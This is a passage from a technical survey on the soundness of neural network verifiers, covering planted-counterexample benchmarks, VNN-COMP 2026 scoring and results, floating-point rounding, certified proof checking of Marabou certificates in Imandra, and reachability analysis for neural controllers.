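The training data were random points, each with one of two labels. For half of the points, Zhou and colleagues picked a counterexample at random near a corner of the box around the point. They then trained the network toward two conflicting goals. It had to give the counterexample the wrong label, but only by a margin of 0.01, because a larger margin would have made the counterexample easier to find. It also had to give the correct label to every point that an adversarial attack found during training. New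 attack points tended to undo what the network had learned from older ones, so they kept reusing the points from the last 300 rounds.

Zhou and colleagues planted ten counterexamples in each of the 26 networks. They then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every counterexample the attacks found, which left 206 of the 260. They measured distances in two of the networks, where a counterexample lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labelled point, although the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

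Researchers tested the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten false properties as proved when they split cases on the network's neurons, and fewer when they split the box of inputs. An average-pooling layer slides a window across a grid of numbers and averages the numbers inside it. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. In these networks it moved by a different amount, so the bounds were unsound, and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

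The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false properties as proved, 19 of them for vision transformers and 10 for a network that used the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how the tool worked with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has found the specific cause.

The planted counterexamples exposed the pooling bug because they do not depend on a second verifier. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed it, since the two verifiers would often have agreed on the wrong answer, as Z3 and CVC4 once did on a string formula. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a tool that runs out of time also passes. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither could handle the vision transformers. PyRAT also proved fewer of the ordinary properties that Zhou and colleagues had mixed in. On networks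 with one convolutional layer, for example, it proved 25% of them, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the same scores for the year before. One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, so a tool that guesses still gains points on average if it is right more than 15/16 (93.75%) of the time.

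One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the extremes of a network's outputs by sampling, and reports a property as proved if the extremes it finds satisfy the condition. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The judges credited SobolBox with 204 of them and counted only two wrong answers of any kind against it, fewer than they counted against several tools that do compute proofs.

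These are the totals for the competition's main track, which had 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Credited proofs | Credited counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
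| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column counts invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's huge total is weak evidence of false proofs, because a last-minute bug garbled the counterexamples it had found. The single penalty for α,β-CROWN also seems to be for a bad counterexample, since no other tool answered that problem and so none could have contradicted a proof with a counterexample of its own.

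That problem came from SoundnessBench. The α,β-CROWN team had entered a new set of 60 properties of two networks, some of them with planted counterexamples, and seven tools solved at least one:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
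| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample for each of the eight properties that NeuralSAT got wrong, so NeuralSAT must have either reported false proofs or returned counterexamples that failed the check. The two leading tools found most of the counterexamples, whereas the verifiers in the 2024 tests missed nearly all of them. This makes the set less useful for testing those two tools, because a tool that finds a property's counterexample won't give a false proof of that property.

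Vibecheck, which came second overall, was written by an AI system. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It was recorded as solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers, but how strongly this supports the correctness of its proofs depends on how the judges detect a false one.

The judges usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, and if nobody can, the proof counts as correct. The competition therefore catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. Many of the tools also share techniques or code. For example, SuperSimple relies on auto_LiRPA too.

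ACT, which finished tenth, was credited with proving all 200 properties in a benchmark of vision transformers, where α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, and ACT may have proved them all, but its other results give reason for doubt. It proved only 35 of 200 properties of more conventional image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Marabou's unsound 100% score in 2023 was apparently also on the vision transformer benchmark.

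A few problems have known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 random Boolean formulas, half of them satisfiable, that its author translated into networks. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. SuperSimple's 14 wrong answers all came from satisfiable formulas in this set. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers for scoring, and in the longer term they want to require a proof certificate with every unsat answer.

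### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Verifiers usually treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, but computers run it in *floating-point arithmetic*, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. It can represent 100,000,000 exactly, but the next larger number it can represent is 100,000,008. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition:

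- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each neuron in a network computes a sum like this, often with thousands of terms. ONNX, the file format people use to exchange networks, does not necessarily fix the order of the additions, so the same file can give different results on different machines.

The results normally differ only in the last few digits, but an attacker can design a network whose behavior depends on the difference. For example, the network could behave well when the sum above is 1 and misbehave when it is 0. A verifier that calculates with real numbers would find that the sum is always 1 and prove the network safe, but on a device that adds from left to right, the sum would be 0 and the network would misbehave. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on adversaries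 who exploit rounding, and reports that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the verifiers' safety proofs.

Verifiers also round in their own calculations. If the true lower bound on an output is slightly negative and rounding makes it positive, the tool reports a false proof even about the real-number network. A tool can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as VeriPhy does. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point numbers, but in 2026 they limited this claim to calculations on ordinary processors. They entered that year's competition on a machine with a graphics card.

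Rounding can also break properties that look too obvious to check. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is sometimes used in networks in place of smoother functions that take longer to compute. In real arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, as Manino and colleagues show, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Floating-point numbers just above 16 are farther apart than those just below, so adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up, and the quotient falls.

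One remedy is to verify the program that will actually run. To test how well this works, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For many of the functions, the team established the right answer by trying every possible 32-bit input.

The eight tools tested were general-purpose verifiers for C programs, such as CBMC and ESBMC, which have to follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong, counting both false alarms and false proofs. Many of the problems call functions from C's mathematical library, which the tools do not fully support, but supplying the code of those functions barely helped.

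The same work also gives some idea of how often rounding matters in networks that nobody designed to fool verifiers. Manino and colleagues translated 208 VNN-COMP problems with known counterexamples into C. A known counterexample still worked in 206 of them, and none worked in the other two. They could not run a similar test on the properties that verifiers had proved, so they had to trust the verifiers for those.

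### The rule on tolerance

The competition's judges have to deal with rounding whenever they check a counterexample. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 1, and its true maximum is 0.99995. One tool proves the property. Another returns the input that produces 0.99995, which counts as a violation under a tolerance of 0.0001.

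Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the box. The judges run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, on an ordinary processor. If the output breaks the condition without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If the output falls short of breaking the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses any. In the example, both tools would score, so a correct proof would not be penalized, but the disagreement between the two answers would remain unresolved.

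Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because ONNX Runtime rounds too. If an output is 0.9999999 in real arithmetic and ONNX Runtime computes 1.0000001, the counterexample counts as valid, and a verifier whose answer was correct for the real-number network is penalized. Fixing the software version makes the judges' decision repeatable, but a device that adds in a different order may still compute a different output for the same network.

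## Checking Marabou's proofs about neural networks with a verified program

Marabou, the verifier that reported false proofs in the 2023 competition, can produce certificates for some of its unsat answers. Komendantskaya (2025) explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that researchers adopted certificates because a mature neural network verifier is a complex library for several platforms, and proving all of it correct would be close to infeasible. Developers of SMT solvers had faced the same problem and decided to check each answer instead.

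### Linear constraints and case splits

Marabou looks for a counterexample. In a ReLU network, every step except the ReLUs is linear, so Marabou can use a *linear programming* solver for most of the work. Such a solver either finds values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exist. Marabou handles the ReLUs by splitting the problem into cases.

Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes f = ReLU(x) and g = ReLU(−x), and outputs y = f + g. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. If the user claims that y is always below 1.5, Marabou searches for an input with y ≥ 1.5.

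For each ReLU, Marabou adds a variable for the difference between its output and its input. Here these are s = f − x and t = g + x. Leaving out a few variables that Marabou would also create, the network becomes three equations:

1. f + g − y = 0
2. f − x − s = 0
3. g + x − t = 0

Marabou also computes starting bounds of 0 and 1 for f and g, and of 0 and 2 for s and t.

These constraints alone do not rule out a counterexample. They allow x = 0, f = g = s = t = 0.75 and y = 1.5, although f should be ReLU(0) = 0. Marabou therefore splits on f. Either f is *inactive*, which means x ≤ 0 and f = 0, or it is *active*, which means x ≥ 0 and f = x, so s = 0. The extra variable s lets each case change only the bounds, not the equations.

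If f is inactive, then y = g, which is at most 1, so y cannot reach 1.5. If f is active, the linear constraints still allow x = 1, g = 1 and y = 2, so Marabou also splits on g. With g inactive, y = x. Adding x ≤ 1 and 1.5 ≤ y then gives 0 ≤ −0.5, a contradiction. With g active, y = x − x = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

The certificate is a tree with the same splits. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers, one for each equation:

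| Leaf | Multipliers | Sum of the multiplied equations | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f inactive | 1, 0, 0 | f + g − y | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| f active, g inactive | 1, 0, 0 | f + g − y | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| f active, g active | 1, −1, −1 | s + t − y | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |

The sum has to be 0, because each equation has 0 on its right-hand side. But the bounds keep it below 0, so the leaf has no solution. Such a list is a *Farkas certificate*. The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that one exists whenever the linear constraints contradict each other. Marabou can construct it while its linear solver runs.

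To check a leaf, the checker scales the equations and adds them, substitutes the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one, and tests whether the result is negative. It needs no linear solver and no strategy for choosing splits.

At a split, the checker must ensure that the two cases cover every possibility. The certificate specifies only which ReLU Marabou split on, and the checker confirms that the network contains that ReLU. It then works out the bounds for the active and inactive cases itself and checks both branches. Marabou can also split on the size of a single variable, for example into x ≤ 0.3 and x ≥ 0.3. The certificate then gives only the variable and the number 0.3, so even a faulty certificate cannot describe two cases with a gap between them.

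### From a C++ checker to a verified one

Omri Isac and colleagues introduced these certificates and a checker written in C++ in 2022. The checker was much simpler than Marabou, but nobody had proved it correct. It also used floating-point numbers, as Marabou does, so rounding could make it accept a leaf whose proof is invalid.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues ported the checker to Imandra, an industrial theorem prover, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023). Imandra's users write programs in a subset of OCaml and prove theorems about them, so the theorems apply to the same code that runs. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of unlimited length.

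Marabou still calculates the multipliers in floating point, but any multipliers that make the largest possible value negative give a valid proof. Suppose that rounding changed the multipliers of the last leaf in the table from 1, −1, −1 to 1, −0.9999, −1. The terms would no longer cancel exactly, and the largest possible value would be −1.4999 instead of −1.5. That is still negative, so the proof would still be valid.

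By 2023 the team had proved only some basic facts of linear algebra about the checker. It had also tested the checker on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ version but took less than 40 minutes on every example. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the next version, which had a proof for the check at the leaves.

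Desmartin, Isac and colleagues published the full proof in 2025 in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They proved that, for any query and certificate, if the checker accepts the certificate, no assignment of values satisfies all of the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints.

The proof works upward from the leaves. If a leaf had a solution, substituting it into the summed equations would give 0, but the checker has established that the sum is negative. For a split, the team proved that every solution of the undivided problem also solves one of the two cases, which follows from the definition of ReLU.

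The checker's soundness depends on only half of the Farkas lemma, that a valid list of multipliers rules out a solution. The other half, that such a list always exists when there is no solution, concerns whether Marabou can produce a certificate. The Imandra proof of the first half is nearly 200 lines long, including supporting lemmas.

### Checking takes longer than solving

To test the verified checker, Desmartin and colleagues used two sets of problems that Marabou solves quickly. One was about a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The other was about robot controllers with 32 ReLUs. They left out 50 of the 506 certificates because these were 5 megabytes or larger. Both checkers accepted all the others. The average times were:

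| Problems | Certificates checked | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker therefore needed more than four times as long as Marabou had needed to find the answer. Checking is usually the easier task, and the C++ times show that the certificates are not the cause of the delay. The team suspects that exact arithmetic and linked lists slow the program down. Linked lists are convenient in proofs, but the program has to walk through a list to reach an item in the middle. A faster version seems possible, since verified SAT checkers also started out slow and Philipp's is now about as fast as unverified ones. However, a SAT checker needs neither exact fractions nor machine numbers, and computing with exact fractions will always be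 slower than with machine numbers.

The team also switched off some of Marabou's optimisations for these tests, most importantly the *bound-tightening lemma*. In the example, once f is active and x ≥ 0, the input of g is −x, which cannot be positive, so g must be 0. Marabou can record this as a lemma and skip the split on g. The lemma needs its own justification, made up of a rule about how ReLUs behave and multipliers that prove the bound on −x. The Imandra checker has code for such lemmas, but the soundness theorem does not cover it.

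### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Without these lemmas, verifying larger networks is impractical, because the number of cases can double with each ReLU. But Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it finds it, whether or not the proof will need it, so the certificates become enormous. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per proof for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Each list has one number per equation, and each network has roughly 600 equations, so a proof can contain about 180 million numbers, many of them zero.

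Their remedy, published in November 2025, has two parts. Whenever Marabou finishes a leaf, the program works backward from the contradiction, marking the lemmas whose bounds the contradiction used, then the lemmas that those lemmas used, and so on. Marabou can delete unmarked lemmas once it has finished with that part of the tree.

The program also looks for lemmas that a proof uses but could do without. Suppose the sum at a leaf is at most −2, and one lemma lowered the upper bound of a variable with coefficient 1 from 1 to 0. With the old bound, the sum is then at most −1, which is still negative, so the leaf does not need the lemma. Starting with the lemmas that contribute least removes as many as possible from each list, though not necessarily from the proof as a whole. One variant therefore starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, since dropping one of those may make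 many more unnecessary. In the tests, it did about as well as the simpler order.

These are the averages before and after minimization with that variant:

| Benchmark | Activation units per network | Lists of multipliers | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 s → 8.2 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 s → 365 s |
| cersyve (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 s → 2.8 s |
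| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s |

Proofs shrank by 37% to 82%. Marabou itself took up to 20% longer, but it ran out of memory less often. With 16 gigabytes, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. With only the backward search switched on, Marabou never ran out of memory, although it ran out of time on 29 problems. The number of unsat answers rose from 82 to 107.

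Nobody has to trust the minimizer, because if it deletes a lemma that the proof needs, the sum at some leaf is no longer negative and the checker rejects the certificate.

However, Isac and colleagues measured all of this with the C++ checker, and they list a verified check of the lemmas as future work. As of November 2025, the checker with a soundness proof had handled networks of up to 137 ReLUs, while checking certificates for networks of 1,750 ReLUs depended on unverified code and floating-point arithmetic. Even the unverified checker can give users a warning they would not get without a certificate. On one ACAS Xu problem, Marabou either ran out of memory or reached an answer whose certificate failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding errors in the proof-producing version are the reason.

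### Trust in the query

Anyone who relies on the verified checker also relies on Imandra. Its automation follows the tradition of ACL2, a prover that doesn't pass every inference through a small LCF-style kernel. More of Imandra may therefore have to be correct than of Isabelle or HOL4. Users can have Imandra extract the checker to ordinary OCaml for speed, but then they also trust the extraction, the OCaml compiler and the library for exact arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues think someone could repeat the work in Isabelle, Lean or Rocq.

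A larger gap lies between the network and the query. The theorem is about a table of equations, a list of bounds and a list of ReLUs, all of which unverified code produces from the user's files. The bounds include the starting bounds for the ReLUs inside the network, which the verifier calculates before the search begins.

A bug in Marabou could still lead the checker to accept a certificate for a false claim. In the small example, the claim that y stays below 0.9 is false, since y = 1 when x = 1. Suppose a bug made Marabou start with the bounds f ≤ 0.4 and g ≤ 0.4 instead of f ≤ 1 and g ≤ 1. With the multipliers from the first table, the three leaves would give at most −0.5, −0.5 and −0.9. The checker would accept the certificate, and the theorem would still be true, because no assignment satisfies those wrong bounds. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to the original question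 about the network.

Proving that a translator reads network files correctly will be hard, because nobody has fully defined what the files mean. Most tools read networks in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The ONNX documentation explains how to calculate a convolution, a basic operation in image recognition, in a single vague sentence. For several other operations, it refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. A working group has begun to write a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

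Cordeiro and colleagues describe another translation, which they call the *embedding gap*. A network that controls a car reads numbers that other code has scaled from metres and kilometres per hour, often to lie between −1 and 1. A property about distances must be scaled the same way before a verifier can use it, and a mistake in the scaling produces a correct proof of the wrong property. The specification language Vehicle lets people state a property in terms of the real problem, and its compiler turns the property into queries for Marabou. This makes mistakes less likely but adds the compiler to the trusted code.

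The certificates also don't cover the cases in which Marabou is known to have been wrong. Its false proofs of 2023 involved vision transformers and a network with tanh, but Marabou produces certificates only for piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU. A user who required a certificate would have rejected those false proofs, but could not have used Marabou to verify those networks.

### Proving parts of a verifier correct

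Some researchers have tried to verify the verifier itself, one part at a time. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that automatically proves the soundness of bounding rules, the formulas that tools such as α,β-CROWN use to replace a ReLU with straight lines. Experts had proved such rules sound by hand, which is slow.

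A developer first writes the rule in a small language called ConstraintFlow. One common rule, for a ReLU whose input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, gives u(x − l)/(u − l) as an upper bound on the output. For l = −1 and u = 1, this is the line (x + 1)/2. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver to check whether the rule could ever give a false bound. This is difficult because the rule has to hold in every possible network. ProveSound therefore uses a *symbolic network*, a small stand-in for any part of any network to which the rule could apply, so that a single proof covers networks with any number of layers.

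The proof covers the formula, not the program that people run. Singh and colleagues do not try to verify libraries such as auto_LiRPA, which are large and written in general-purpose languages. A soundness proof for the formula would not have revealed the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, where the code applied the formula to windows it did not fit.

*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) concerns VERAPAK, a verifier written in Python that divides the box of inputs into smaller boxes and sends each one to another verifier. The team modelled the dividing step in Dafny, a language whose verifier uses Z3 to prove that programs meet their specifications. They proved that the engine always produces the right number of boxes, that every box lies inside the original, that no two overlap, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. Together,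 the last three properties ensure that no region with nonzero volume is left out. For example, if each side of a rectangle 10 units wide and 8 units high is divided into four, the engine produces 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2 units, whose areas add up to 80, the area of the original rectangle.

They also proved that the dividing eventually stops, even if the other verifier answers "unknown" every time, because floating-point numbers cannot get arbitrarily close together and a box can therefore be halved only a limited number of times. For a side of length 1, the limit is 149 halvings. For an image of 784 pixels, this allows 116,816 halvings in a row, and the number of boxes can double each time, so a user may never see an answer despite the guarantee.

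The Dafny model has about 400 lines, of which roughly 100 describe the algorithm, and Dafny checks it in just over two minutes. But VERAPAK runs the Python code rather than the model, and the model uses exact numbers. Davis and colleagues therefore ran the Python functions on 100,000 generated boxes and tested whether the results had the properties they had proved for the model. They found no violations.

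These tests allow for small rounding errors, so they can miss small gaps. When the published formula divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts in double precision, one part ends at 0.6 and the next starts at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies inside it, but the tests would also have missed a much wider one. The model also assumes that NumPy's sorting function works. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the other verifier correctly decides whether each box is safe.

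Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) also used Dafny in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, to verify code that makes such a decision itself. Their program answers a narrower question, whether a small change to a given input could change the network's classification. It relies on a limit to how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads by 3, and no lead can shrink by more than 10 per unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the classification.

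If that limit is too low, the program can certify inputs as robust when they are not. Earlier programs often estimated the limit by *power iteration*, which repeatedly applies a layer's weights to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. Each measurement covers only one vector, so it may fall short of the true maximum growth but can never exceed it. Tobler and colleagues showed that people could exploit the resulting errors in existing certifiers. Their own program avoids this mistake, but a limit that has to hold for all inputs is often pessimistic, so the program will also fail to certify some robust inputs.

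The approaches leave different things to trust:

| Approach | What the proof covers | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's certificates, checked in Imandra | Each accepted answer about a query | Imandra; the translation from network to query, including starting bounds |
| ProveSound | The formulas for bounds, in any network | The SMT solver and ProveSound; all code that implements the formulas |
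| VERAPAK in Dafny | A model of how the tool divides the inputs | Dafny and Z3; the Python code; the verifier that judges each box |
| Robustness certifier in Dafny | The certifying function itself | Dafny, Z3 and the compiler; the match between the mathematics and the running network |

For someone who needs one particular answer, Marabou's certificates leave the least to trust, because the answer can be checked without trusting the search that found it. A bug in Marabou's linear solver, choice of splits or parallel code can at worst produce a certificate that fails the check. ProveSound and the VERAPAK proof each rule out one kind of mistake, but most of the running code must still be trusted. However, ProveSound's results apply to the methods that handle the largest networks, which Marabou's certificates do not cover.

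### Certificates from GPU verifiers

The fastest verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, rarely produce certificates, partly because of how they calculate bounds. On the small example, they would do better than Marabou. For all x between −1 and 1, (x + 1)/2 is at least ReLU(x), and (1 − x)/2 is at least ReLU(−x). These two bounds add up to 1, so y ≤ 1, and these verifiers can prove the claim without splitting.

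A certificate for this argument would have to justify the lines, which multipliers for the network's equations cannot do. Isac and colleagues say this is why such methods are harder to certify. The extra rule for ReLU is simple, since a straight line lies above the function on an interval if it lies above it at both ends. A curved function such as tanh needs a proof about the curve itself, and each further type of layer needs another rule.

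Speed is another obstacle. Graphics cards handle thousands of cases at once in 32-bit arithmetic, and a tool that had to save the details of every case would soon fill its memory, as Marabou did on far smaller networks. If a tool proves a property by a margin of 0.0000001, checking the proof in exact arithmetic may also show that the margin was only a rounding error.

A tool could still produce a certificate by recording its splits and the final slopes for each case. A checker could then repeat only the last bound calculation, with safe rounding. The checker would skip the tuning, which takes much of the time, but it would still need correct rules for every layer.

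In November 2025, Isac and colleagues knew of only a handful of attempts to make neural network verifiers produce proofs. Certificates were still uncommon in late 2026, and that year's competition awarded full points for answers without them.

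## Reachability tools for systems with a neural controller

A verifier such as Marabou or α,β-CROWN proves properties of a single run of a network. A network that controls a car runs many times a second, and each output affects its next input. *Closed-loop verification* therefore covers the network together with the *plant*, the physical system it controls. Most tools for this compute a *reachable set*, which should contain every state the system can reach from given starting states. They can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute a larger set that encloses it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the set covers.

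### One control period at a time

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a cruise-control problem from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify physical systems. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons takes the gap to the car ahead and both cars' speeds as input and outputs an acceleration, which the controlled car keeps until the next output. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and for the next five seconds (50 control periods) the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds.

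A tool works through the periods in order:

1. It starts with a set of states. Here the gap is between 79 and 100 metres and the car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second.
2. It bounds the network's output over the whole set, using methods like those of network verifiers.
3. It encloses the plant's motion during the next 0.1 seconds, for every state in the set and every acceleration within the bounds.
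4. It compares this enclosure with the unsafe states. The states at the end of the period become the starting set for the next one.

The third step is the new one. A differential equation gives only the rate at which a quantity changes, and its solution usually has no exact formula. Many tools therefore use a *Taylor model*, a polynomial that approximates the solution together with an interval that bounds the error. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) works through the equation x′ = x², where x starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25 and changes for 1/8 of a time unit. The approximation at time t is z + z²t, and the tool guesses that the error stays within ±0.125. Assuming that guess, it puts the approximation back into the equation and calculates that the error would lie between about −0.047 and 0.082. This range is inside the guessed interval, so a fixed-point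 theorem guarantees that the true error is too. For z = 1.25, the polynomial ends at about 1.445 and the true solution at about 1.481, an error of about 0.036.

The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use to represent sets and in how they connect the second step to the third. A *zonotope* is a symmetric shape with flat sides, stored as a centre and a list of directions. A polynomial zonotope can also have curved sides, and a *star set* adds linear constraints on how far the shape extends in each direction.

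| Tool | Bounds on the network | Enclosure of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Its own methods, such as replacing the equation with a linear one and bounding the error |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| NNV | Star sets | CORA, with the translation tool HyST |
| Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express | Taylor models, layer by layer | Taylor models |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds from auto_LiRPA | Taylor models from the library Flow* |

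*POLAR-Express* (2023) divides reachability tools for systems with a neural controller into two classes. CORA, NNV and JuliaReach combine an analysis of the network's output range with a reachability tool for the plant. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express track how the output depends on the state, across the network and over several control periods. Suppose the next state is x + u, the network computes u = −0.5x, and x is between 1 and 2. A tool that keeps only the range of u, from −1 to −0.5, computes that the next state is between 0 and 1.5. A tool that keeps the formula u = −0.5x computes that the next state is 0.5x, which is between 0.5 and 1. Both answers are sound, but the first interval is three times as wide, and the extra width carries over into the next period.

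### The code that joins the trusted base

A reachability tool depends on all the code that bounds the network and adds more code that must be correct, including set arithmetic. Sets become more complicated with each operation, so tools regularly replace them with simpler, larger ones. If a replacement leaves out a corner of the original set, the proof doesn't cover the states in that corner. Tools also split the starting set to get tighter bounds. For one quadrotor problem, CROWN-Reach used 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes, and the code that creates and combines them must not lose any.

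The integrator, the code that encloses the solution of the differential equation, must apply the error test correctly at every step, and there may be thousands of steps. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), CORA covers 20 seconds of flight in 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds.

The link between network and plant is short, but it can contain the scaling mistakes of the embedding gap. In TORA, an ARCH-COMP problem about a cart on a spring, the tool has to subtract 10 from one controller's output and multiply the outputs of the other two by 11. ARCH-COMP has no standard file format that could prevent such mistakes. Its organisers share the plant's equations as, for example, MATLAB functions and the property to be proved as plain text, and each team has to transfer both to its own tool.

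Rounding matters in every part. Even if a tool rounds its bounds outward, as VeriPhy does, a compiler may undo this by rearranging the calculation. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) cites a warning that GCC, a widely used compiler, is not guaranteed to switch off every optimisation that depends on the rounding direction, even with the option meant for such code. Sasaki and colleagues describe JuliaReach's plant algorithm as sound and based on interval arithmetic, where outward rounding is normally used. Their descriptions of CORA and CROWN-Reach do not mention rounding.

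The trusted computing base also includes the platform. CORA and NNV run in MATLAB, a commercial product, and Kaulen and colleagues list a graphics card as a further requirement for CORA in the 2025 network competition. JuliaReach depends on the Julia compiler, and recent changes to that compiler slowed JuliaReach so much that its developers restructured the Taylor model libraries, which bound the plant. In the 2015 comparison, the older reachability tools SpaceEx and PHAVer already had at least tens of thousands of trusted lines of code, without any code for neural networks.

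### How one wrong bound spreads

In a closed loop, an error in one period affects all later ones. Suppose the plant follows x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u, and a bug makes the tool's lower bound on u too high by 0.02 at every step. After one step, the lower edge of the computed set is 0.02 too high. At the next step, the plant multiplies this error by 1.1 and the bug adds another 0.02, for a total of 0.042. After *k* steps, the error is 0.02 × (1.1^*k* − 1)/0.1. If the factor is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the plant shrinks earlier errors, and the total stays below 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

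| Steps | Loss with factor 1.1 | Loss with factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 0.20 |

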